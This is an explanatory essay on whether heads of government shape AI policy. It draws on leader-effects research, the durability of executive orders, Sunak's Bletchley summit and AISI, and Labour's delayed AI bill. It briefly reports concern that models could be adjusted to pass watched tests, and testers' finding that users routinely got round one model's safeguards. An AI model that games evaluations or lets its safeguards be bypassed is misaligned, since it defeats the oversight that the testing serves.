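# Whether national leaders' personal involvement shapes AI governance policy

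## How to tell whether a leader made a difference

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, public institutions and agreements through which governments try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Ministers, legislators and officials do most of this work, but since 2023 presidents and prime ministers have also become personally involved. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the US president Donald Trump cancelled an executive order on AI in May 2026. Other leaders have promised AI laws that never came. Historians and political scientists have long argued about how far individual leaders shape events, and the same question now applies to AI policy.

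It is hard to tell whether a leader made a difference because leaders usually act when other people already want the same thing. Suppose that a powerful new AI model alarms the public. Civil servants draft proposals, newspapers demand action, allied governments start work on rules, and the prime minister then gives a speech promising a new regulator, which opens a year later. The speech may not have caused this, because another prime minister with the same officials, voters and allies might have opened the same regulator at the same time. Leaders who want credit also have good reason to campaign for measures that will probably pass anyway.

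Byman and Pollack think individual leaders matter, but they describe colleagues in international relations who think domestic politics, institutions and competition between states outweigh any single leader's influence. An essay published by Good Authority, a political science site, takes a middle position. It argues that leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine or when an emergency has one obvious way out. In situations between these extremes, several options are reasonable, and different leaders will often choose differently. AI policy since 2023 plausibly belongs in this middle group, since governments facing the same technology have done anything from passing binding laws to almost nothing. But nobody can run the same situation again with a different leader, so the evidence is always indirect.

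### Definitions and instruments

*Leader involvement* means action that a head of state or government takes personally (a speech, call, meeting, signature, appointment or veto), rather than action by the government in general. A *leader effect* is the difference between the policy that resulted and the policy another leader would have produced in the same circumstances. A *durable commitment* is a rule, body or budget that still operates after the leader who made it has left office or lost interest.

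A leader can be involved in a policy without affecting it, as when a president holds a grand ceremony to sign a law that any rival would also have signed. A leader can also affect policy with almost no involvement, as when a prime minister ignores a draft bill that a rival would have championed. And a leader can change policy a great deal for three years without any of the changes lasting.

How much difference a leader made depends partly on the policy instrument. Speeches and declarations take little effort and bind nobody. A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company or state that no court or regulator can enforce. An AI developer might promise to allow pre-release testing of frontier AI, in which a government or outside expert examines the most capable general-purpose models of the time for dangerous abilities before the public can use them. An *executive order* is a US president's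 written instruction to federal agencies. Statutes take longest and usually need the consent of people the leader does not control.

| Instrument | Whose agreement the leader needs | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Nobody's | The leader or a successor drops the subject or says the opposite |
| International declaration | The other governments that sign | A government ignores it, and no court can object |
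| Voluntary commitment | The company or state that makes the promise | The company or state changes its mind and bears the bad publicity |
| Executive order | Nobody's, though the order needs a basis in statute or the Constitution | A later president revokes it alone, a court strikes it down, or Congress overrides it or withholds money |
| New agency | Often nobody's, if it sits inside an existing department; otherwise the legislature's | A successor renames, merges or closes it, unless a statute protects it; either kind can lose its budget |
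| Statute | The legislature's | The legislature repeals or amends it, or a court strikes it down; weak enforcement can hollow it out |

Formality also matters for promises between states, according to international relations research reviewed in *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024). Governments like informal agreements because they are flexible, but that flexibility also makes them easier to abandon. Formal pledges hold better, partly because breaking one damages a state's reputation.

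Executive orders are the instrument people most often call weak. A president can amend or revoke an earlier order by issuing a new one, as Thrower notes in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, an order lets a new president set policy sooner than a law or regulation would, but the policy may be less likely to outlast the administration. For example, in April 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, and George W. Bush later revoked Clinton's order.

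### Deaths in office as a natural experiment

The best-known attempt to measure leader effects, *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken 2005), examines whether a country's economic growth changes when its leader changes. Growth also affects who governs, because voters tend to re-elect incumbents during booms and fast growth makes coups less likely. Comparing growth before and after elections would therefore not show whether a new leader caused the change.

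They solved this by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident, such as a heart attack or a plane crash. The timing of such a death is close to random with respect to the economy, which makes it a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that works much like a random draw.

Jones and Olken compiled a list of 1,108 leaders who governed 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. The researchers excluded 28 assassinations, since a killing may reflect turmoil in the country. That left 65 natural deaths and 12 accidents, including those of Mao Zedong, Jawaharlal Nehru and Harold Holt, the Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving in 1967. Usable growth figures existed for 62 of the 77. The researchers dropped five more cases because the death followed too soon after another leader's death in the same country, leaving a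 final sample of 57. These leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader in power but otherwise broadly similar, and growth in the preceding year did not predict the deaths.

For each death, the researchers took average yearly growth in income per head over the five years afterwards and subtracted the average over the five years before, leaving out the year of the death. Growth varies from year to year, so some change is normal even if leaders make no difference. In that case, the change in growth has a variance of 2σ²/T, where σ² is the variance of the yearly noise in a country's growth and T is the number of years in each window. Dividing each squared change by 2σ²/T and averaging over all the deaths gives a statistic, J, that should be near 1 if leaders do not matter.

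J came out at 1.312, so growth shifted more around these deaths than noise would explain. The size of the leader effect follows from it. Let θ be the change in yearly growth that comes with one standard deviation of leader quality, and assume that successive leaders are unrelated to each other. Then

θ = √((J − 1)σ² / T).

With σ at about 6 percentage points and T at five years, θ is roughly 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. That is a large effect. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost exactly zero. In Mozambique, for example, income per head shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

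The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If leaders did not matter, a J this large would turn up by chance about 6 times in 100. In a second test, which ranks each change against changes in other years in the same country, the figure is about 2 in 100. When Jones and Olken moved the comparison back five or six years, when the leader was still alive, they found no effect, as expected. They also left out the two years after the transition, in case the upheaval of a sudden death explained the result. The main test gave about the same result as before, but the figure for the ranking test rose to about 17 in 100.

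Berry and Fowler (2021) develop this objection in *Leadership or luck?*. They simulated countries where all leaders are equally able but every handover harms the economy, and found that the method based on deaths would detect leader effects that do not exist. Their own test uses all leaders, not just those who died. It shuffles the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping the length of every term, and checks whether the real order fits the growth record better than the shuffled ones. The real order does fit better, so this test also finds that world leaders influence their economies, and the general finding does not depend on the 57 deaths alone.

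Both studies found that the effect was concentrated in autocracies. Jones and Olken split their sample by a standard index of political institutions. J was 1.621 for the 29 autocrats, which implies an effect of 2.1 percentage points of growth a year, and 1.000 for the 22 democratic leaders, the value expected from noise alone. Among the autocrats, the effect was strong for nine who ruled without political parties and undetectable for fifteen whose countries had parties. Jones and Olken concluded, in agreement with the sociologist Max Weber, that leaders matter where other institutions are weak.

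Most of the leaders who have taken up AI governed democracies such as Britain, the United States and South Korea, but the result for democracies does not settle whether they made a difference. It rests on only twenty-two deaths, and the test can only detect a difference between a leader and the actual successor. If parties choose similar people, or voters allow only a narrow range of policies, the test finds no effect even if an unusual leader could have changed a great deal. Jones and Olken also point out that growth is a very demanding outcome, since it is easier to believe that leaders influence government policies than that they move the whole economy.

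Their results on policy are mixed. Inflation shifted after the deaths of autocrats but not of democrats. They found only weak signs of change in government spending and none in armed conflict, and they had tariff data for just 16 of the 57 deaths. Evidence from within a democracy gives more support to the view that leaders matter. Berry and Fowler found that US state governors influence fiscal policy and crime, though not the overall prosperity of their states. *Do party leaders influence roll-call voting in congress?* (Fowler 2026) finds that ordinary members of the US Congress cast more extreme votes after a relatively extreme leader replaces a relatively moderate one. An AI rule is much more like a budget or a vote than a national growth rate, so a democratic leader could well affect AI rules even if growth figures show no effect.

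### Which leaders mattered

Evidence that leaders matter in general does not show which leaders mattered. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's contribution to economic growth since 1950. They borrowed a method that education researchers use to judge teachers from pupils' noisy test scores. They start with growth under a leader, remove shocks that hit the whole region in the same year, partly adjust for growth under the country's other leaders, and shrink the result towards zero. They shrink it more when the leader served briefly or the country's growth is erratic, because luck then explains more of the record.

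Of 646 leaders who served at least three years, only 44 had an effect on growth distinguishable from zero, 26 of them positive and 18 negative. The other 93 per cent may also have made a difference, but there was too little evidence to tell. Seretse Khama of Botswana comes first, as many economists would expect, but Deng Xiaoping, whom people often credit with China's boom, does not make the list because growth in China was too erratic and was also high under most other Chinese leaders.

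The obvious way to judge leaders, by average growth during their terms, was less accurate than assuming that all leaders were identical. In simulations where the true effects were known, using average growth produced a typical error of 3.22 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points when leaders were assumed to be identical. Even the best method only reduced the error to 1.28 points.

This challenges popular verdicts more than it challenges Jones and Olken. Easterly and Pennings start from a model in which leaders matter, and they estimate that leaders differ by a standard deviation of 1.33 percentage points, close to the earlier figure of about 1.5. They find a weaker contrast between regimes. The spread of leader quality is 1.35 points in autocracies and 1.04 in established democracies, a difference that could be due to chance. Growth is also much noisier in autocracies, which makes individual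 autocrats harder to judge. Democratic leaders account for 16 of the 44 significant cases, more than their share of the sample.

The method also credits a leader with everything that happened during the term. Emílio Médici, president of Brazil from 1969 to 1974, ranks eighth in the world, although Brazilians often credit the economic boom of those years to the finance minister, Delfim Netto. In AI policy, too, an adviser or minister may have done the work that a leader announced. Researchers also have far less data on AI policy than on growth, with only a few years and a few dozen governments to study and no agreed yearly measure of success. No statistical test will settle what a particular prime minister did for AI safety, so the argument has to rest on the details of each case.

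### How long executive orders last

The evidence on durability is more direct, at least for the United States, because the government records what happens to each executive order. Lowande and Poznansky examined nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74 per cent of the non-ceremonial ones. An order had an 11 per cent chance of being revoked during the next full presidential term. That chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the president who signed the order had a friendly Congress.

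*Between Two Fires*, a study of 2,951 orders issued from 1955 to 2013, also covers amendments. Presidents revoked 972 of these orders (32.9 per cent) and made substantive amendments to 330 (11.2 per cent). The revocation figure is higher partly because the study covers different years and counts some orders as revoked when a later order replaced all their content.

These totals include changes that presidents made to their own orders. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents were revoking orders they had signed themselves in about 29 per cent of revocations. *Between Two Fires* counts the changes that successors made in their first year after three handovers between parties. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders and amended 8, Barack Obama revoked 9 of Bush's and amended 4, and in 2017 Trump revoked 11 of Obama's and amended 2.

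The typical executive order outlasts the presidency that issued it, but it is also routine and administrative. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* reports nearly the same annual average of reversals after a change of party (7.8 per cent) as when one party kept the White House (7.1 per cent), but adds that the few orders that set policy are the ones that keep changing. Thrower (2017), in *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, likewise links an order's survival to both its own features and the later political climate. An order on a contested subject such as AI is therefore less likely to last than the 74 per cent figure suggests.

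Whether an order survives also depends on what it does. Lowande and Poznansky separated orders that release, move, alter or earmark government property or staff from orders that create commissions, request recommendations or set procedures. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of the first kind and 30 per cent of the second. Cancelling an order to sell land achieves little once the land is sold. When Joe Biden paused construction of Trump's wall on the Mexican border in 2021, the sections already built remained. But orders of the first kind have become rarer. They made up most executive orders until the early 1950s, but only about one in five since Ronald Reagan's presidency. An AI order that mainly asks agencies for reports and guidelines is of the second kind, which presidents have revoked more often.

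Formal survival is also not enough for durability as defined above. An order can remain formally in force for decades while no agency acts on it, and it would still be included in these counts as surviving.

### Tests for a single case

For a particular leader and a particular AI policy, the practical approach is to check three things: timing, comparison with other countries, and survival.

*Did the policy change when the leader changed or intervened?* This is the nearest equivalent to a death in office. The evidence is strongest when little else changed. If a new president reverses a policy within days, while the technology, the companies and the civil service are the same as the week before, the change of government is the likely cause. The party may still be responsible rather than the individual, so a handover within one party is more informative. A mid-term intervention can be better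 still. When a leader blocks a measure that officials have already drafted, the draft shows roughly what would have happened otherwise. Elections are weaker evidence than deaths in office, because voters may have chosen the new leader to get the new policy.

*Did similar countries without such a leader do the same?* Easterly and Pennings compared each leader's growth record with growth elsewhere in the region, and the same reasoning applies to laws and institutes. If several governments set up AI testing bodies in the same year, and only one had a prime minister who campaigned for it, shared pressures are the better explanation. Binding laws that passed without any leader's campaign are therefore as useful as evidence as the famous initiatives. But governments copy one another, so a second country's institute may exist because the first country's leader promoted the idea. The comparison would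 then hide a real effect.

*What survived?* A leader's work has survived if a rule still binds, a body still has staff, or a budget still pays for work. The usual time to check is when the leader leaves office, but interest can fade much earlier because voters seldom reward a government for preventing a disaster. A law that every party supports will last whoever signed it, so its survival isn't evidence that the signer made a difference. A quick repeal can be better evidence that leaders matter, because it shows that the next leader wanted something different.

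## Rishi Sunak, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced much of the public to advanced AI. In March 2023 his government published a plan for AI that focused on economic growth and proposed no new rules for the most powerful models. In November he hosted 28 countries and the European Union at a summit on the dangers of those models. The same party and prime minister were in power throughout, so this is a useful case for asking how much a leader's own decisions mattered.

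### From white paper to summit

The government's March white paper left existing regulators to supervise AI in their own fields. Ministers accepted that models like ChatGPT might strain this approach but thought it "premature" to regulate them, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman.

On 24 April Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce that would report directly to them. (Foundation models are large systems, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many different tasks.) The taskforce's purpose was at first mainly economic. According to the UK Government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go to infrastructure and to AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also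 wanted Britain to become a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but most of the announcement was about growth, hospitals and schools.

Concern about AI was growing outside government. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. A Conservative MP cited the letter in Parliament. In May the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies discussed AI at their summit in Hiroshima. That month Geoffrey Hinton, a British pioneer of the technology, resigned from Google to speak freely about its dangers.

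On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account from people with knowledge of the meeting. They said Sunak surprised his visitors by raising the risks himself. He reportedly asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, invited them to a summit in the autumn, and got each of them to promise the government access to new models before release.

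That version can't be right in every detail, because the declaration, a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Either the visitors had told Sunak about it in advance or the people who described the meeting had merged two conversations. It is also unclear whose idea the summit was. TIME's sources remembered Sunak inviting the executives to an event he was already planning, while Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued for Britain to lead one.

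Sunak announced the summit on 7 June in Washington, where he sought President Joe Biden's backing. Five days later he told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. On 18 June he appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter, to chair the taskforce. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described safety research as a key focus for the months before the summit. The taskforce had been set up largely to promote growth, but eight weeks after its launch it had turned towards safety, and its funding was still £100 million.

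Nobody had settled what "early or priority access" meant. British officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. The companies refused, since handing their most valuable property to one government would invite the same request from others. The officials dropped the demand and, according to TIME, privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface, but the companies might watch the tests and adjust their models to pass. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs and the testers would enter no classified information. A tester could ask about a harmless virus, for example, because a model that gave expert help with that could probably help with a dangerous one too.

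In September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak gave his main speech on AI at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. He warned in the speech (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023) that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most extreme and unlikely case, humanity could lose control of it. He added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this yet. He argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and said Britain would therefore set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to test new models. He also confirmed that he had invited China to the summit and proposed an international panel of experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments. He promised no new law, saying that Britain's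 answer was "not to rush to regulate".

### What governments and companies agreed

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Few heads of government came. Giorgia Meloni of Italy was the only G7 leader there besides Sunak, as Bloomberg News noted in *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). Biden sent his vice-president, Kamala Harris. The heads of the main AI companies attended, as did Elon Musk, the owner of the AI company xAI.

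On the first day the governments published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The United States, China, India and the European Union were among those that signed. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries, support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

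None of the signatories to the Bletchley Declaration promised to restrict models, pass laws or submit to inspections. The declaration sets no deadline except for the next meeting and has no procedure for countries that ignore it. The signatories also recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", which left each government free to choose its own. It was still the first time that all the leading AI powers had signed a joint statement about catastrophic risk.

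Sunak announced a second agreement, on testing, the following day. It covered fewer countries than the first, with ten governments and the European Union taking part but not China or India. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI also took part. Sunak called this a "landmark agreement" to test new models before their release. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is worded more cautiously. The participants "recognised the importance" of working together on tests of national security, safety and social risks, before and after deployment. Governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they could do so safely.

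The companies' commitment was therefore voluntary and vague. The statement did not oblige developers to hand over a particular model by a particular date, wait for the test results, or change anything if the testers found a problem. Perrigo pointed out in TIME (*U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, 2023) that three of the companies had already promised Britain early access in June. Sunak did not explain what the new agreement added, though on paper it mainly brought in more companies and governments.

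As a result of the Bletchley summit, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, agreed to chair an international report on the science of AI risk, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next summits. Sunak also turned the temporary taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI).

### What Sunak chose and what he inherited

In April 2018, more than five years before the Bletchley summit, a committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of Parliament, suggested that the government hold a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. Unlike Sunak's summit, it was to be about the ethical use of AI. The committee thought many of the hopes and fears about the technology, including superintelligent machines, were "out of kilter with reality", and it wanted governments to concentrate on more ordinary problems such as bias and privacy.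 Neither Theresa May, the prime minister at the time, nor Boris Johnson, who replaced her in July 2019, held the proposed summit.

Johnson raised extreme risks in September 2019, when he asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the elderly or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". Ritchie and colleagues found no immediate policy action after the speech. His government's AI strategy, published two years later, dealt mainly with growth, bias and jobs, and discussed catastrophic risk only in a final section that proposed future work.

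Johnson and Sunak led the same party and both warned an international audience about AI, but only Sunak followed his warning with money, staff and a summit. This suggests that a speech alone achieves very little. The contrast is weaker evidence that Sunak was more committed, because circumstances had changed so much. In 2019 there was no ChatGPT, and the heads of the leading companies were not jointly warning about extinction. Johnson was also occupied with leaving the European Union and then with the pandemic, and he might have acted as Sunak did if he had been prime minister in 2023.

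ChatGPT's release does not fully explain the change in policy, because the government still considered new rules for such models premature in its white paper four months later. The change came between April and June, when Sunak was meeting the company heads and public warnings were multiplying. Any prime minister would have come under some of that pressure. Sunak responded by putting extreme risks at the centre of government policy, though not all his ministers gave them the same weight. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told a technology audience that, for her, the biggest risk was missing out on what AI could offer.

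Inviting China was also Sunak's decision, and another Conservative leader might easily have decided otherwise. Members of his party who favoured a harder line towards Beijing opposed the invitation. Sunak's team thought that an agreement without China would mean much less, but they did not know whether China would accept. In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak recalled that some people had told him not to invite China and others that he would never get its agreement. "Both were wrong," he said. The immediate effect of the invitation was China's signature on the declaration, but China declined to sign the declaration at the next summit, in Seoul six months later.

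Credit for the AI Safety Institute is harder to divide. TIME has reported that Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the main AI companies, helped design the taskforce that became the institute in the spring of 2023. He then became one of Sunak's two representatives in the negotiations before the summit. Officials modelled the AI taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. Sunak funded it and gave it a direct line to his office. He also personally asked the companies for access, which a junior minister would have found harder.

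The United States announced its own institute during the summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) concludes that the British process heavily influenced both. But a British official told Bloomberg News that Washington had shared its plans months earlier, so the American institute may have resulted partly from Britain's example and partly from pressures that both countries felt. The American institute had $10 million for 2024 and 2025, while Britain had committed £100 million. Sunak probably made the British body larger and earlier than it would otherwise have been, even if some kind of testing office was likely under any leader.

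His decision not to legislate was the least distinctive of the four. May's government had preferred "agile" regulation, Johnson's had called its approach "pro-innovation", and Sunak's white paper kept Johnson's phrase. During the summit his AI minister, Jonathan Berry, confirmed that the government planned no AI bill for the coming session of Parliament. In February 2024 ministers accepted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable systems, but proposed none. Labour, then in opposition, demanded such rules at the time and promised them in its 2024 manifesto, but did not introduce them quickly once in power. A different prime minister in 2023 might well not have legislated either.

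### Why he did it

Sunak described his involvement as a duty. He told the Royal Society that it would have been easier to speak about AI's opportunities, but that responsible leaders had to deal with unlikely dangers if the consequences were serious enough. Gill, of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, thought Sunak should be taken at his word, observing in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023) that the summit was unlikely to win many votes. Sunak was far behind in the polls, with perhaps a year left in office, and could have chosen a more popular subject.

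But Gill also saw that the lack of time could be a sign of another motive. Sunak might have concluded that leading the world on AI was his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. That would explain why he arranged an international summit before Britain had settled its own rules. The two explanations are compatible, because a leader who wants to be remembered will naturally choose a subject he cares about.

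Britain's position after Brexit gave Sunak another reason to seek a role in AI governance. When he announced the summit, the government argued that leaving the European Union allowed it to act "more quickly and agilely" on AI. Asked in Washington why the United States would listen to a mid-sized country, Sunak replied that Britain was a global leader in AI. He also told the Royal Society that a reputation for safe AI would bring jobs and investment to Britain. These motives would have applied to any prime minister at the time, so they help to explain why Britain wanted a role but not why that role concerned human extinction.

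Some commentators suspected that Sunak was thinking about his next job. On the evening of 2 November he interviewed Musk on stage and did not challenge several of Musk's bold predictions, including one that work would become optional. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* (2023), called the conversation "oddly deferential" and reported speculation that Sunak might move to Silicon Valley if he lost the election, as the former deputy prime minister Nick Clegg had done.

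Sunak lost the general election in July 2024. In October 2025 he became a part-time senior adviser to Microsoft and to Anthropic, whose chief executive he had met in Downing Street in May 2023. He said he would give the pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. The government's appointments watchdog barred him from lobbying ministers on the companies' behalf during his first two years out of office. The posts show that his record on AI did him no harm with the industry, but they are poor evidence of what he wanted in 2023. His conduct in office doesn't settle the question either, since he declined to regulate, which suited the companies, but his officials also demanded their model weights, which plainly did not.

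### The case against the summit and the case for it

Many critics thought Sunak had chosen the wrong risks. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* objected that he was concentrating on speculative catastrophes while AI was already causing harm. Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that industry had completely captured the conversation. She argued that if companies set the terms of the debate, the rules that follow will protect their position. But she welcomed what looked like a late widening of the agenda to nearer-term risks. Vidushi Marda, a delegate based in Bangalore, asked why most of the civil society groups in a supposedly global discussion were American or British.

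Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had told the public about grave dangers and then declined to do anything binding about them. Sunak held that AI companies could not mark their own homework, but testers who needed the companies' permission to examine their models were only a partial solution. Sunak replied that a government has to understand a technology before it can write sensible laws for it. That is a reasonable argument for studying the technology first, but he never set out what his testers would have to find before he would legislate.

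Others doubted that Britain was leading. Two days before the summit, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and Harris gave a speech in London during the summit. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg News that the Americans had "cut across" the event. He warned that it could become a triumph of style over substance if Britain did not start regulating soon.

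The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* is the fullest defence of the summit. It was written by Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day. He conceded that the agreements were thin on detail and that the Musk interview was silly. But he argued that governments were at least discussing AI's dangers early, whereas engineers had built the internet without planning for its abuse. Britain had not competed with other countries to host the summit, so the realistic alternative was no meeting at all. Deadlines also make bureaucracies produce things, and Martin thought the American announcements could equally be a sign that a smaller country had prompted a larger one to act. That claim is difficult to check, since American officials had their own reasons for the order.

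Martin shared some of the critics' worry about the focus on extreme risks. He recalled that governments had once prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" while paying too little attention to the software flaws that led to theft and disruption every day. He feared that talk of extinction could similarly divert effort from addressing AI's present harms.

Before the summit, Gill wrote that the gamble would have paid off if, three years later, Britain was at the forefront of an international scientific network that set the global agenda. By July 2026 AISI had brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments. The report is the successor to the one Bengio agreed to chair at Bletchley. This meets the scientific part of Gill's test, but the part about setting the agenda is more doubtful, because no government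 has to act on the report.

### AISI after its founder

AISI's funding soon exceeded the original £100 million. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has listed a budget of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It recruited well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but found that this one moved as fast as a start-up.

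By January 2025 the institute's staff had tested 16 models, at least three before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They check whether a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, how well it can act without supervision, and how easily a user can get round its safeguards. In a joint test with the American institute, they found that users could "routinely" circumvent the safeguards on a version of Claude.

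AISI's tests do not certify that a model is safe. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the science of testing was too weak to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies. AISI often does not disclose its results or whether a company acted on them. TIME concluded in early 2025 that the institute had not yet shown that its tests made AI systems safer. Outsiders can see that it has access and expertise, but they have much less evidence of what these have changed.

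Sunak's defeat in July 2024 was the first test of whether AISI would last. Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute and much of the network around it. Starmer's ministers asked Clifford, who had prepared the Bletchley summit, to write their plan for using AI to promote growth. On 14 February 2025 they renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle, by then technology secretary, narrowed its remit to concentrate on crime and national security and leave out bias and freedom of speech. Sunak had promised tests for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Labour kept the work on extreme risks, which critics in 2023 had called speculative, and dropped much of the work those critics had wanted to strengthen.

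The institute then survived a second handover, when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. Cavanaugh and Singer, in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (2026), describe it as the anchor of Britain's influence on AI governance. Earlier that year, Anthropic had given AISI's testers early access to its Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities. No other body outside the United States received this access.

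AISI still has no legal power to demand a model, delay a release or order a change. It depends on what companies choose to show it, and Irving has acknowledged that this gives staff a reason to stay on good terms with them. A law could require companies to share information, though the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends against turning AISI into a regulator, on the grounds that this would threaten its standing as an independent technical body.

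AISI's lack of power probably helped it survive. It sits inside a government department and no statute protects it, so either of Sunak's successors could have closed it without asking Parliament, but neither had much reason to. Companies had little cause to lobby against a body that could not fine them, and Labour had attacked Sunak for doing too little about AI risk, so closing his institute would have been hard to explain. AISI was also useful to ministers, because few other governments could examine an American company's most powerful models before release. By the time Sunak left office, it had a staff and working relationships with the companies that a new government would have needed years to rebuild, whereas his declaration and speeches had left his successors with nothing comparable to lose.

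## The British AI law promised under Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on making sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). Labour won, and Keir Starmer's government delivered the ban. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, but by early December 2026 neither had introduced a bill to regulate the AI companies.

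Starmer personally promoted AI's economic benefits and left the promised law to his ministers. Burnham took office with little apparent interest in AI, but by the end of November he was warning that people might lose control of it. They led the same party, were elected on the same manifesto and had the same AI minister, so the handover should help show how much the law depended on the prime minister.

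### Two years of delay

The monarch opens each session of Parliament by reading a speech, written by ministers, about the laws they plan to pass. The King's Speech of July 2024 said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models. The list of bills published with the speech did not include an AI bill, so ministers had repeated their promise without setting aside any parliamentary time for it.

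Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted a law. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* quotes him saying Labour would put existing voluntary codes "on a statutory footing" and require the leading developers to release their safety data. He also said losing oversight of advanced AI would be catastrophic. In November 2024 he told a conference the legislation would come within a year.

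In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the AI bill, which they had planned to publish before Christmas. Labour sources told the newspaper that the government wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, now planned a larger bill for the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety.

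Starmer moved Kyle to another department in September 2025. By January 2026 the official position was much like that in Sunak's 2023 white paper. When a member of the House of Lords asked about superintelligent AI, a minister answered that existing regulators would supervise AI, informed by AISI's findings, according to Westminster Brief. The Guardian reported in September 2026 that work on mandatory pre-release testing had lapsed in Starmer's last months as prime minister. Starmer's weak position may explain that lapse just as well as his priorities do, because a government about to change its leader seldom starts a contested bill. By September 2026 the session for which Kyle had planned his bill was under way, but there was still no AI bill.

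### What Starmer campaigned for

Starmer personally launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan with a speech in London on 13 January 2025. Matt Clifford, who had helped to prepare Sunak's summit, wrote the plan's 50 recommendations. They included zones where data centres would get planning permission and electricity faster, a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing capacity by 2030, and much wider use of AI in public services. Starmer said he wanted to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy. He also said that Britain would test and understand AI before regulating it, which had been Sunak's argument for waiting.

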